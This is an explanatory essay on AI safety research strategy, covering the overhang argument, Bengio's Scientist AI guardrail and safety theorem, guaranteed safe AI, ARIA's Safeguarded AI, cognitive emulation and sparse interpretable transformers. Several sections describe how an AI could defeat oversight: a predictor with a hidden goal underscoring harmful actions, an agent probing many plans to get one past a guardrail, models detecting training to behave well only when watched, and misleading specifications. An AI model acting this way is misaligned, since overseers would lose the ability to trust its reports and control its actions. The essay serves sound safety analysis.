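An overhang is unused capacity, such as idle chips or unapplied methods, that could later produce a sudden jump in capability. If safety researchers hold back a useful method, someone may eventually apply it to much more powerful models, leaving people little time to adapt. On this view, using the method early makes later progress more gradual.

Paul Christiano, who defended his work on RLHF partly on this ground, gave an example in 2023. Suppose a discovery makes AI look as good today as it otherwise would have in a year. He thought it plausible that this would bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because investors still need time to raise spending, manufacturers to improve chips, and newcomers to learn the field. More impressive AI speeds these processes up, but by less than a full year. Safety researchers would therefore lose a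 year of early work and get back half a year of later work, when models are more like the dangerous ones.

If a year of later work is worth v years of early work, and the world gets back a fraction r of the lost year, the net effect in years of early work is rv − 1. In Christiano's illustration, r is 0.5 and v is 2, so the net effect is zero.

| Share of the lost year that returns later | Later work worth the same | Later work worth twice as much | Later work worth five times as much |
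|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| A fifth | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3, and that the overhang effect offset only part of the harm. But he thought he might change his mind if good safety work turned out to begin only once models were capable enough to study. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that it did. If so, v was high in 2023, and faster progress then may have done less harm than it seemed, or even some good. The same reasoning gives less support to speeding up now, because the time researchers would lose has become valuable.

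The value of r is also uncertain. One commenter described preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies in which a large advance did not slow the rate of progress afterwards. That would make r zero, and early acceleration would be a pure loss however valuable later work is. Another commenter thought closing an overhang was clearly good only if someone would almost certainly close it anyway, and if closing it early did not attract more investment or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT did attract more investment. Automating AI research could further weaken Christiano's reasoning, which relied partly on the time people take to learn the field, though chip factories and data centres would still take time to build.

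Conjecture objects that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities, because fully exploiting current methods also speeds up AI progress. It adds that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, so each advance is a gamble. A defender of Christiano's view replied that Christiano had never denied the first point. He had claimed that closing an overhang is one benefit of new capabilities, which people should weigh against the downsides.

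Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that some safety work has to wait until people are actually building AGI. Nobody can write tests for AGI's source code, for example, before the code exists. A related argument for hurrying is that that stage should come as soon as possible so the real work can begin. Byrnes sees no reason to rush, since it will come sooner or later anyway.

A more careful version of the argument is that safety work in the final stage matters most, and that it will go better if that stage comes early, before too much spare computing power has accumulated. Byrnes does not think the final stage should be people's main focus. He considers the second claim fragile because it depends on guessing which obstacles to AGI will be overcome last. He also believes there is already a massive surplus of computing power for anyone who discovers how to build AGI, so hurrying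 would not prevent one.

### Whether a careful leader spreads good practice

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on competitors copying a leading company's responsible practices. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that self-interested choices in a market can serve everyone, and believes people underestimate it.

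This is Amodei's account of his own company's success, and he describes the mechanism using only "X" for the practice. Zvi thinks the effect is real and usually good, but suspects it could mislead other companies. Candidates know that Anthropic looks for people who share its values, so they may say a practice matters to them to get the job. Anthropic's competitors would then overestimate how much that practice helps with recruitment.

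OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators is a more visible example of one company following another, since Altman made it in response to a public essay by Amodei. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also had its own reasons to accept inspection. A company slightly behind the frontier could also have published an essay like Amodei's.

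Zvi objects that leading also draws rivals into a race for capability. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. Rivals can respond to such a competitor by copying its safety practices, trying to overtake it, or both.

In a 2023 online discussion, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to advanced AI by 3 to 5 months over the previous nine months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. The critic called this a vague guess. The critic could not observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, but thought the true effect could be larger because early products attract money and talent, which speed up later ones.

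Another participant replied that releasing a product several months early does not bring advanced AI forward by the same amount. Companies would have continued their research in the meantime, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much without ChatGPT before it. Policymakers would also have taken notice later. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect than the critic did, but they do not show that the effect was negligible.

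If the guess were right, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in late 2026 would offset less than half of even the lowest figure, unless the company extended it considerably. This assumes the whole field slowed by six weeks, which is unlikely when only one company has postponed a model.

The participant who answered the critic had worried more about acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. By 2023 the race had already begun, and one more competitor seemed likely to add less to it. The effect of founding Anthropic may therefore be a poor guide to how much a researcher would add to the race by joining the company now.

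The critic also predicted that a careful company would oppose any policy that substantially slowed its own progress, because it must attract investors and talented staff. As of 2026, this prediction looks only partly correct. Amodei has asked Congress for mandatory waits that would slow Anthropic along with its rivals, but he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

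## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's candidate for a system to build outside the scaling race. It would predict what happens without trying to make anything happen. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in February 2025. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a partly mathematical argument that its central component, the Predictor, would be safe.

According to the 2025 proposal, removing any one of the three ingredients of agency (intelligence, the ability to act, and goals) would prevent most of the danger of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and only report probabilities. A goal here is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program trained to estimate as accurately as possible whether a photograph shows a cat has no such preference, but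 it acquires one if its developers count every missed cat as two mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues expect scientists to use the system for research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that checks other AI systems' actions in advance. Suppose a company's agent proposes to delete a folder of old backups to clear space on a server. Before the agent can go ahead, the guardrail estimates whether the deletion would permanently destroy data the company needs. The figures in this example are made up, but the steps follow the 2026 design.

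### Separating what people say from what is true

LawZero would convert the text before training to keep the Predictor from picking up writers' goals along with their knowledge. Each record in the converted dataset is either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of programs, and proven statements. A communication act records who said something, where, and when. Most ordinary sources count as communication acts. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record only that this claim appeared on the society's website in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is true.

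In the folder example, the server log records that nobody has opened the files for 14 months, which is a measurement. The office manager wrote in a March email that nobody needs the folder, which is a communication act. The email is evidence about whether anyone needs the folder, but the dataset does not list the manager's claim as a fact.

Most writing consists of claims, so the data would contain few plain facts outside science and mathematics, and the Predictor might never learn what "X is true" means in other subjects. The design therefore adds a component called the Explainer, which suggests unobserved statements that might account for a record. Whenever someone claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its suggestions, and the Predictor must give that statement a probability.

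Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain what many people say in many languages more simply than a separate explanation for each statement. But a widely shared belief can explain the same statements, so the Predictor might learn to report what most people believe instead. The 2026 paper treats this as something to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated. It sets requirements for converting the text but gives no finished algorithm.

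### Turning evidence into probabilities

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior probability and updating it on all the data. Suppose that before the email, the probability that nobody needs the folder is 70 per cent. If nobody needs it, there is a 90 per cent chance that the manager would write such an email. If somebody does, there is still a 30 per cent chance, because the manager may not know. Bayes' rule then gives

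(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875,

which leaves a 12.5 per cent chance that someone needs the folder.

The Explainer then adds another statement, that an intact copy exists elsewhere, and the Predictor assigns it a probability of 80 per cent. If the two matters are independent, the chance that deletion would permanently destroy needed data is 0.125 × 0.2, or 2.5 per cent. For harder questions, the system would try several sets of intermediate statements and average the results. People could read these statements to see how it reached an answer.

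No computer could calculate the exact posterior for every statement about the world, so a neural network would approximate it. The network's training loss, a measure of its error, would be zero only if every answer matched the posterior. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues concluded that more computing power should make Scientist AI safer, whereas it makes a misaligned agent more dangerous. But computing power cannot make up for missing evidence. If no record shows that the finance team uses the folder every two years, even a perfect calculation could underestimate the risk.

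### Training that ignores consequences

If LawZero rewarded the Predictor whenever staff accepted its answer about whether a deletion was safe, the Predictor could score well by calling deletions safe when staff wanted to make them. The 2026 design prevents this through consequence invariance, the rule that training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of using its answers. Developers may still train it to predict those effects. If a deletion goes badly, they may add a record of the event to the data for a later training run, but may not use that record to correct the current Predictor.

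The rule also prevents developers from choosing between saved versions by how well they performed after release. A company could not keep a version because customers liked it best, which would be an unusual restriction on a commercial product.

The formal definition uses relabellings of the future, written σ, which swap futures that were equally likely beforehand and leave the past unchanged. If Q(y | x) is the probability the Predictor gives to y when x is true, the Predictor is consequence-invariant if

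Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such relabelling. The ideal posterior always meets this condition. A partly trained network may not, so the design requires only that the training process treat a network and its relabelled version alike.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Published forecasts can influence which way it moves. An invariant predictor cannot steer the number towards 5 from every position, because swapping up and down would turn that behaviour into steering towards −5, and one predictor cannot do both. It can steer the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

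The definition therefore rules out a goal only if some relabelling turns the goal into a different, equally likely outcome. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. It is hard to say which equally likely outcome would correspond to an AI system escaping human control. Bengio and colleagues also concede that testers could hardly confirm invariance from a system's behaviour, so checking it would mean examining how the developer trained the system.

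### The guardrail

The guardrail compares the risk of harm if the agent acts with the risk if it does not. It uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The increase in risk is

ln(odds of harm if the agent acts) − ln(odds of harm if it does not),

with negative values counted as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold α, separate program code blocks the action. The Predictor's own answers go through the same check, and the system withholds an answer if releasing it would be too risky.

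If the company would have a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the data without the deletion, deleting it raises the odds of loss about 26-fold, an increase of 3.2 on the logarithmic scale. With α at 0.69, the odds can at most double, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. The agent might then look for a copy on another server. If it finds one, and the probabilities of loss with and without deletion fall to 0.015 and 0.01 per cent, deletion raises the odds by only half and can proceed.

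Because the rule is relative, it can be lenient when the danger is already high. An action that raises the chance of harm from 30 to 40 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.6, so this guardrail would allow it. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, but blocking a deletion could let a server run out of space and crash a hospital's booking system. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis and a safe default action.

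A low risk score can also give an agent false confidence. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that was appealing to have a video restored. SafePred, a different predictive guardrail, gave the agent's plan a risk score of zero, and the agent then treated the procedural conditions for the appeal as satisfied and went ahead with the plan unchanged. SafePred only advised the agent, whereas Scientist AI's guardrail could block it. But neither guardrail's score covers rules or harms that the guardrail was not checking for.

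### The safety theorem

A predictor with a hidden goal could defeat the guardrail by giving harmful actions low scores. The 2026 theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Training is partly random, since it begins with random parameters and uses the data in random order, so the same procedure can produce many different predictors. At every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

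The terms have these meanings:

- A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The limit applies to the whole period of use, and the ideal posterior supplies the probabilities.
- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band, a group of predictors with nearly the same training loss. This share is measured among random networks, before training.
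- C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1 and the theorem is useless. The proof is that training can raise the dangerous share of each band to at most C × R, so the average over all the bands cannot be higher. It is harder to show that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues offer informal arguments for that.

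They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before severe harm results. If each misjudgement had an independent 1 per cent probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They use this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

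But a neural network's errors often share a cause. If a predictor wrongly treats a certain manipulative tone as harmless, it could misjudge all 10,000 messages, and the chance of harm would be close to the chance of that one misconception. An appendix allows for this with a more detailed limit for each band:

exp(K + L + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of possible questions, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns of error become rarer as d grows. N is the number of such patterns. L measures how far random starting parameters favour dangerous predictors, and K measures how far features that affect training happen to distinguish those predictors. If d is a million and Ψ is 0.001, dΨ is 1,000, so the other terms could add up to 500 and the risk would still be negligible. If shared causes reduce Ψ to 0.0001, dΨ is 100, and with the same other terms the limit on the risk is above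 1, so it gives no assurance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can fail if harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so any bias towards dangerous predictors would have to be accidental. Both C and R are hard to measure. Researchers cannot estimate R in the bands that matter simply by sampling random networks, because these almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

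### What the safety case assumes

The inequality needs little beyond a finite C, but the wider safety case depends on several other assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The data and prior are neutral | An attacker plants records that make a dangerous action look safe |
| Factual statements have their ordinary meaning | "X is true" comes to mean "most people believe X" |
| Training ignores the effects of answers | Developers keep the version that customers prefer |
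| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss (R is small) | One misconception causes thousands of harmful errors |
| Training does not favour dangerous predictors much (C is small) | Dangerous predictors happen to be easier for training to find |
| A guardrail with ideal probabilities would be safe over the whole period of use | Many small approved risks add up |

Even with an honest system, the accumulation of small risks is a practical problem. If 100 approved actions each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05, each is far below the threshold of 0.69. But if the increases add up, they total 5, and the odds of harm become about 148 times as high. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions, but they leave the details to future work.

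Designers also have to specify which harm the guardrail checks for. In the folder example it checks for permanent loss of data, so it would miss a deletion that destroyed evidence of fraud if nobody needed the files for business.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested having Scientist AI predict events in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. This removes any reason to choose a forecast for its effects, but the forecast then describes a world slightly different from the real one. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing one adds half the forecast probability to that chance. A forecast of 5 per cent would be right in the imagined world, but publishing it would raise the real chance to 7.5 per cent.

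The 2026 design treats publishing a forecast as an event whose effects the Predictor can estimate. The system searches for a forecast that remains correct after publication, which in this example is 10 per cent (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10). The file guardrail is simpler, because it predicts what would happen if the agent deleted the folder and if it did not.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. If customers ignored any forecast of the bank failing that was below 50 per cent and panicked at anything higher, forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent could both be accurate. Accuracy is then no basis for choosing which to publish, yet the choice affects whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to program code outside the Predictor. That code must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the less harmful forecast. This keeps the choice out of the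 learned network, but the people who write the rules still decide which outcome to favour.

### Hidden goals and imperfect training

A network trained without goals might still develop one. It could answer most questions correctly but understate the risks that matter to its plan. Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would either show up in the written explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors. Training would penalise those errors, and they expect such patterns to be rare.

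The penalty could be tiny, though. If safety questions carry 1 per cent of the weight in training and the network answers one in a thousand of them falsely, its average loss rises by only a hundred-thousandth of the penalty for a single error. The reply therefore depends mostly on C and R being small.

The written explanations may not reveal everything either. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. Bengio and colleagues believe that making the Predictor assign a probability to every step of an explanation partly solves this problem, but they concede that a network might also contain information it cannot express in words.

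A network without hidden goals can still be wrong because training was too short. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which measures the height of each place visited but can leave the searcher unaware of a whole mountain range. If Scientist AI misses the correct theory, it may be confident in a false one. They proposed giving it all existing scientific theories to consider and having the guardrail allow for error in its estimates. If the estimated risk of a deletion were 0.1 per cent but could plausibly be 2 per cent, the guardrail would use the higher figure.

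With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the ideal posterior, so C and R would no longer matter. With limited power, further training makes confident errors rarer, but only on the kinds of questions people normally ask, and an agent looking for a way past the guardrail would ask unusual ones. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 independent harmful plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

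The theorem does not cover such attacks. The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so a guardrail for frontier agents would have to improve as they do. The guardrail could also spend extra time reasoning about suspicious requests.

### When one mistake is enough

The theorem covers harms that require many errors or very large ones. It excludes isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The guardrail could slightly underestimate the risk of deleting the folder, and the company could lose its only copy, without the Predictor having a hidden goal or the theorem failing. The file example therefore shows how the guardrail works but falls mostly outside the theorem's guarantee.

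Lower thresholds would prevent more mistakes but also block more harmless work. Ordinary precautions, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days, may protect the company better than a more accurate forecast. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so that the failure of one safeguard does not lead directly to harm. These safeguards help less against irreversible mistakes, such as publishing instructions for a dangerous pathogen.

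### Whether tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen raised a more basic objection, that people will prefer agents because a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it. He argued that agents should also become more capable, since they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to do. If he is right, the most advanced systems could still be agents even if a pure predictor were perfectly safe.

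In their 2026 reply, Bengio and colleagues say the whole system can act even though the Predictor has no goals. Separate code, which they call the scaffold, could search databases, run simulations or use other tools. The design allows tool use only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, and any component that learns to choose tools must learn from that accuracy alone. Documents the scaffold finds would go through the same conversion as the training data, so an instruction hidden on a website would enter the system only as something that somebody wrote.

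They also argue that the converted data lose no information, so the Predictor could in principle predict text as well as an ordinary language model with the same data and computing power. They have not tested this. Frontier agents also gain much of their skill by trying actions and learning from the results. Consequence invariance forbids the Predictor from learning this way, so even if the claim is true, the scaffold would have to make up for the difference.

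A simple agent could use the Predictor to choose between plans. To clear the server, the scaffold might compare deleting the backups, compressing old logs, and asking the manager what to remove. Suppose the Predictor gives these plans a 95, 80 and 60 per cent chance of freeing enough space, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. The scaffold then compresses the logs. People can read the scaffold's goal in its code, and nobody has trained the Predictor to pursue that goal.

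However, an agent that searches through thousands of plans will tend to find harmful ones if the Predictor underestimates their harm or the designers forgot to forbid it. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand such a search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their 2026 theorem doesn't need one because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the Predictor does not optimise against it. An agent built on the Predictor would optimise against the definition.

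The original guarantee would then apply to one component of the agent. If its assumptions held, the people supervising the agent would have a source of forecasts that was unlikely to be working against them. This would be an advantage over using one possibly deceptive agent to check another. But the guarantee would not establish that the agent's goal is good, that its code is sound, or that several predictors would remain safe when they interact. Developers would also lose the protection of consequence invariance if they trained the Predictor on the results of the agent's actions.

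LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety case does not cover larger agents built on the Predictor, and says that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions. This research makes the project more relevant to what users want, but takes it beyond the part of the design that the theorem covers.

### Experiments so far

As of December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published any results from a trained Scientist AI Predictor. The experiment described on its research page in late November tested existing language models instead. Fornasiere and his co-workers altered the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. They either switched off some of the activity, as developers sometimes do in training, or added random noise. They then asked each model which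 sentence it had been processing when they altered its activity.

All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of alteration. The researchers suggest that a model might use these signals to detect that it is in training, and that this could help it behave well only while developers are watching. The result is relevant to the danger Scientist AI is meant to avoid, but does not show whether the design would avoid it.

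The short-term plan from 2025 is to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail, which would be quicker than training a Predictor from scratch. The 2026 safety case does not cover such a guardrail, because a model that began by imitating people may retain human goals. Bengio and colleagues still propose a similar experiment, in which researchers would further train a pretrained language model on converted data with the new objective, then compare its reasoning and safety with those of ordinary models. A good result would support the method, but the theorem would apply only to a Predictor trained from the start on converted data.

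## Designs meant to be checked by people or by proof

The safety case for Scientist AI depends largely on how LawZero trains the Predictor, and testers could confirm little of it by watching the finished system. Other researchers want systems that people can check directly, perhaps through a mathematical proof of what the system will do, reasoning steps that a person can follow, or a map of the connections inside a network.

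### A proof about a refrigerator

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, 2024) describes a family of systems that come with a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof that a certain harm will not happen or an upper limit on its probability. The paper argues that testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent once engineers had better theory.

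A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose a clinic has a refrigerator for vaccines that must stay between 2 and 8 °C (the other figures in this example are made up). Once a minute, a controller reads the temperature and turns the cooling on if it is 5 °C or higher and off if it is lower. In the world model, the temperature falls by 0.5 to 1 degree a minute with the cooling on and rises by 0.2 to 0.6 degrees a minute with it off. The proof has two cases:

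- From 5 to 8 °C, the cooling is on. A minute later the temperature is at least 5 − 1 = 4 °C and at most 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 °C.
- From 2 °C to just under 5 °C, the cooling is off. A minute later the temperature is at least 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 °C and below 5 + 0.6 = 5.6 °C.

Either way, a refrigerator that starts within the limits is still within them a minute later. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the temperature never leaves the limits. Two short calculations cover every starting temperature and any length of time, which no set of tests could do.

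The controller does not have to be this simple. The clinic could let a neural network decide when to cool, perhaps to save electricity, and have a small program override any choice that might break the limits within a minute. Between 3 and 7.4 °C either choice is safe, so the program would never need to step in. Nobody would need to understand the network. Dalrymple and colleagues do not restrict how developers produce the AI, so a guaranteed safe system could contain a frontier model and differ from the frontier recipe only in how its parts are put together.

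Suppose a nurse leaves the door open, and the temperature rises by 0.3 degrees a minute even with the cooling on. If it was 5.5 °C when the door opened, it passes 8 °C in the ninth minute. The proof is still correct, but it only covers a refrigerator with a closed door. Engineers could add the door to the world model. If the model lets the door stay open indefinitely, no controller can meet the specification, so the verifier will find no proof. If they assume that someone always closes the door within a few minutes, a proof may be possible again, but it now depends on the staff doing so. Proofs about software have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

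They also give a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million per minute, the refrigerator has at least a 99.86 per cent chance of staying within its limits for a day, but the guaranteed chance for a year is only 59 per cent. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent for a year would require an ε of about two in a billion per minute. The real chance may be higher, because an error in the model does not always ruin the vaccines.

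Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend that operators watch for observations that contradict the model and keep a backup system ready. A rising temperature while the cooling is on would reveal the open door after one minute, about seven minutes before the vaccines became too warm.

### People and biology

The refrigerator needs only a few numbers, but most of what people want from advanced AI involves much more complicated surroundings. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very hard to get models and data about the starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees.

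Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that would screen orders for synthetic DNA and reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for proofs that depend on biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that about 40 per cent of RNA is still a mystery.

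The 2024 paper also includes a much easier goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers can state this requirement exactly, because it concerns a list of sequences and a machine. The guarantee would be narrow, since it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate may be impossible, and that an accurate one would itself amount to AGI. They propose giving the verifier a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe whichever of them happens. The clinic could assume that a nurse may open the door at any moment for up to five minutes, without predicting when.

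This works less well for an AI that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, asked how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology. If the set includes every possible reaction to a message, the verifier cannot prove any message safe. If it leaves some out, an AI skilled at manipulation might find one of them. The commenter suspected that the proposal amounts to either not building such systems or using them only for tasks that people can verify, and asked what share of economically valuable work those tasks make up.

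Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an accurate enough world model must be possible if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios. But the AI could have such a model without people being able to read or check it. Their stronger argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a written world model lets people see and dispute those assumptions. This is a good reply to the complaint that the model might be wrong, but it does not make the proof any easier to find.

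Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a developer who built only verified software could not compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to keep the alignment tax low by spreading the initial work over many systems. Once good specifications and tools exist, checking each new system should take much less work than checking the first.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first directed by David Dalrymple. The plan in 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that proofs could help rivals cooperate, because each side can check a proof without trusting the other.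 Developers in an assurance game would need this kind of evidence.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to give a nonprofit £18 million to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought frontier models would soon have many of the abilities he had wanted the nonprofit to develop. ARIA instead put the £18 million into open-source tools that help AI agents write proofs and help people check them. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had also changed direction because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.

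ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. By early December 2026 it was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Their targets range from software containing AI agents to code running on millions of Android devices. Under another call for proposals on ARIA's site, teams would work in eight-week sprints while a separate "red team" attacks what they have verified. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

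The strongest evidence for formal proof comes from software. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. Ammann notes that such proofs have usually required far more effort as systems grow, and she hopes AI will change this. But software suits formal proof because people wrote the rules of the programming language and can state them exactly, so the success of HACMS is little evidence that anyone could prove an agent will treat people well.

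The programme has therefore moved from building an alternative to frontier deployment towards using frontier models as assistants. The assistants need not be fully trustworthy, because a small, trusted program checks each proof. A model could still mislead people by writing a specification that leaves out something important, so Ammann expects people to shift their attention to the specifications and assumptions.

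The new tools may also speed up frontier AI development. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies could use them to train better models, because a proof must cover every case and is harder to fake than a passing score on a set of tests. He called this a "win-win", but it could also advance capabilities more broadly as a side effect, since a model that gets better at formal reasoning may become more capable at other work.

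### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, the company that urges safety researchers not to accelerate AI, proposed a different kind of check in *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023), which aims to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Such a system would work through limited steps of reasoning that a person could follow, so people should be able to tell in advance what it can and cannot do. Conjecture considers this a far simpler goal than full alignment and a useful step towards it.

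For example, a company might want a cheaper paper supplier. One part of the system lists suppliers, another looks up their prices, another removes those that cannot deliver on time, and the last ranks the rest. The part that looks up prices cannot send emails or sign contracts. An employee can read each part's inputs and outputs and find the step where a mistake arose.

Frontier models also write out their reasoning, but a model's chain of thought may omit what actually determined its answer. Cognitive emulation would need the readable steps to produce the answer. This is difficult if a step requires judgement, such as deciding which supplier is reliable. If the designers give that step to a language model, that part of the sequence will be unreadable. They could limit the damage by allowing the model to output only a name from the list of suppliers, so that at worst it would choose a bad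 one.

Long tasks are also hard to review in full. If a project takes a million steps and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, reading them all takes about 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Reviewers could skip some steps if they knew the limits of each part, but parts that are harmless alone can be harmful together. A system that is allowed to read customer records and publish web pages could publish the records, even if each part stays within its own limits. Someone therefore has to check the limits of the whole system, which brings back the problem of specification.

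Conjecture published the goal and the reasoning behind it but few technical details, because other developers were racing to build AI that was as powerful and general as possible. This fits its policy on risky research, but secrecy is especially awkward for a design that is supposed to be easy to check. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, the company says it is building the system as a route to powerful AI without dangerous superintelligence. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published tests showing how capable such a system is or whether it is safer than an ordinary agent, so cognitive emulation remains a research direction whose main claims outsiders cannot assess.

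### Transformers with most of their connections removed

The most detailed evidence on readable networks comes from OpenAI, a frontier developer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers to be easier to understand. They kept the transformer architecture and ordinary pretraining but forced most of the network's weights to be zero, which is the same as removing those connections.

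In a "dense" network, almost every neuron connects to many others, and a single neuron may take part in many unrelated tasks. A network with few connections has less room to spread one concept over many neurons. Training a sparse network starts with all the connections. After each update, a program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, and the share it keeps gradually shrinks. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left.

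Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, the part of the network that can do the task by itself. They found it by freezing as many other parts as possible at their average values while holding the model to a fixed level of performance. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is evidence that the model used it.

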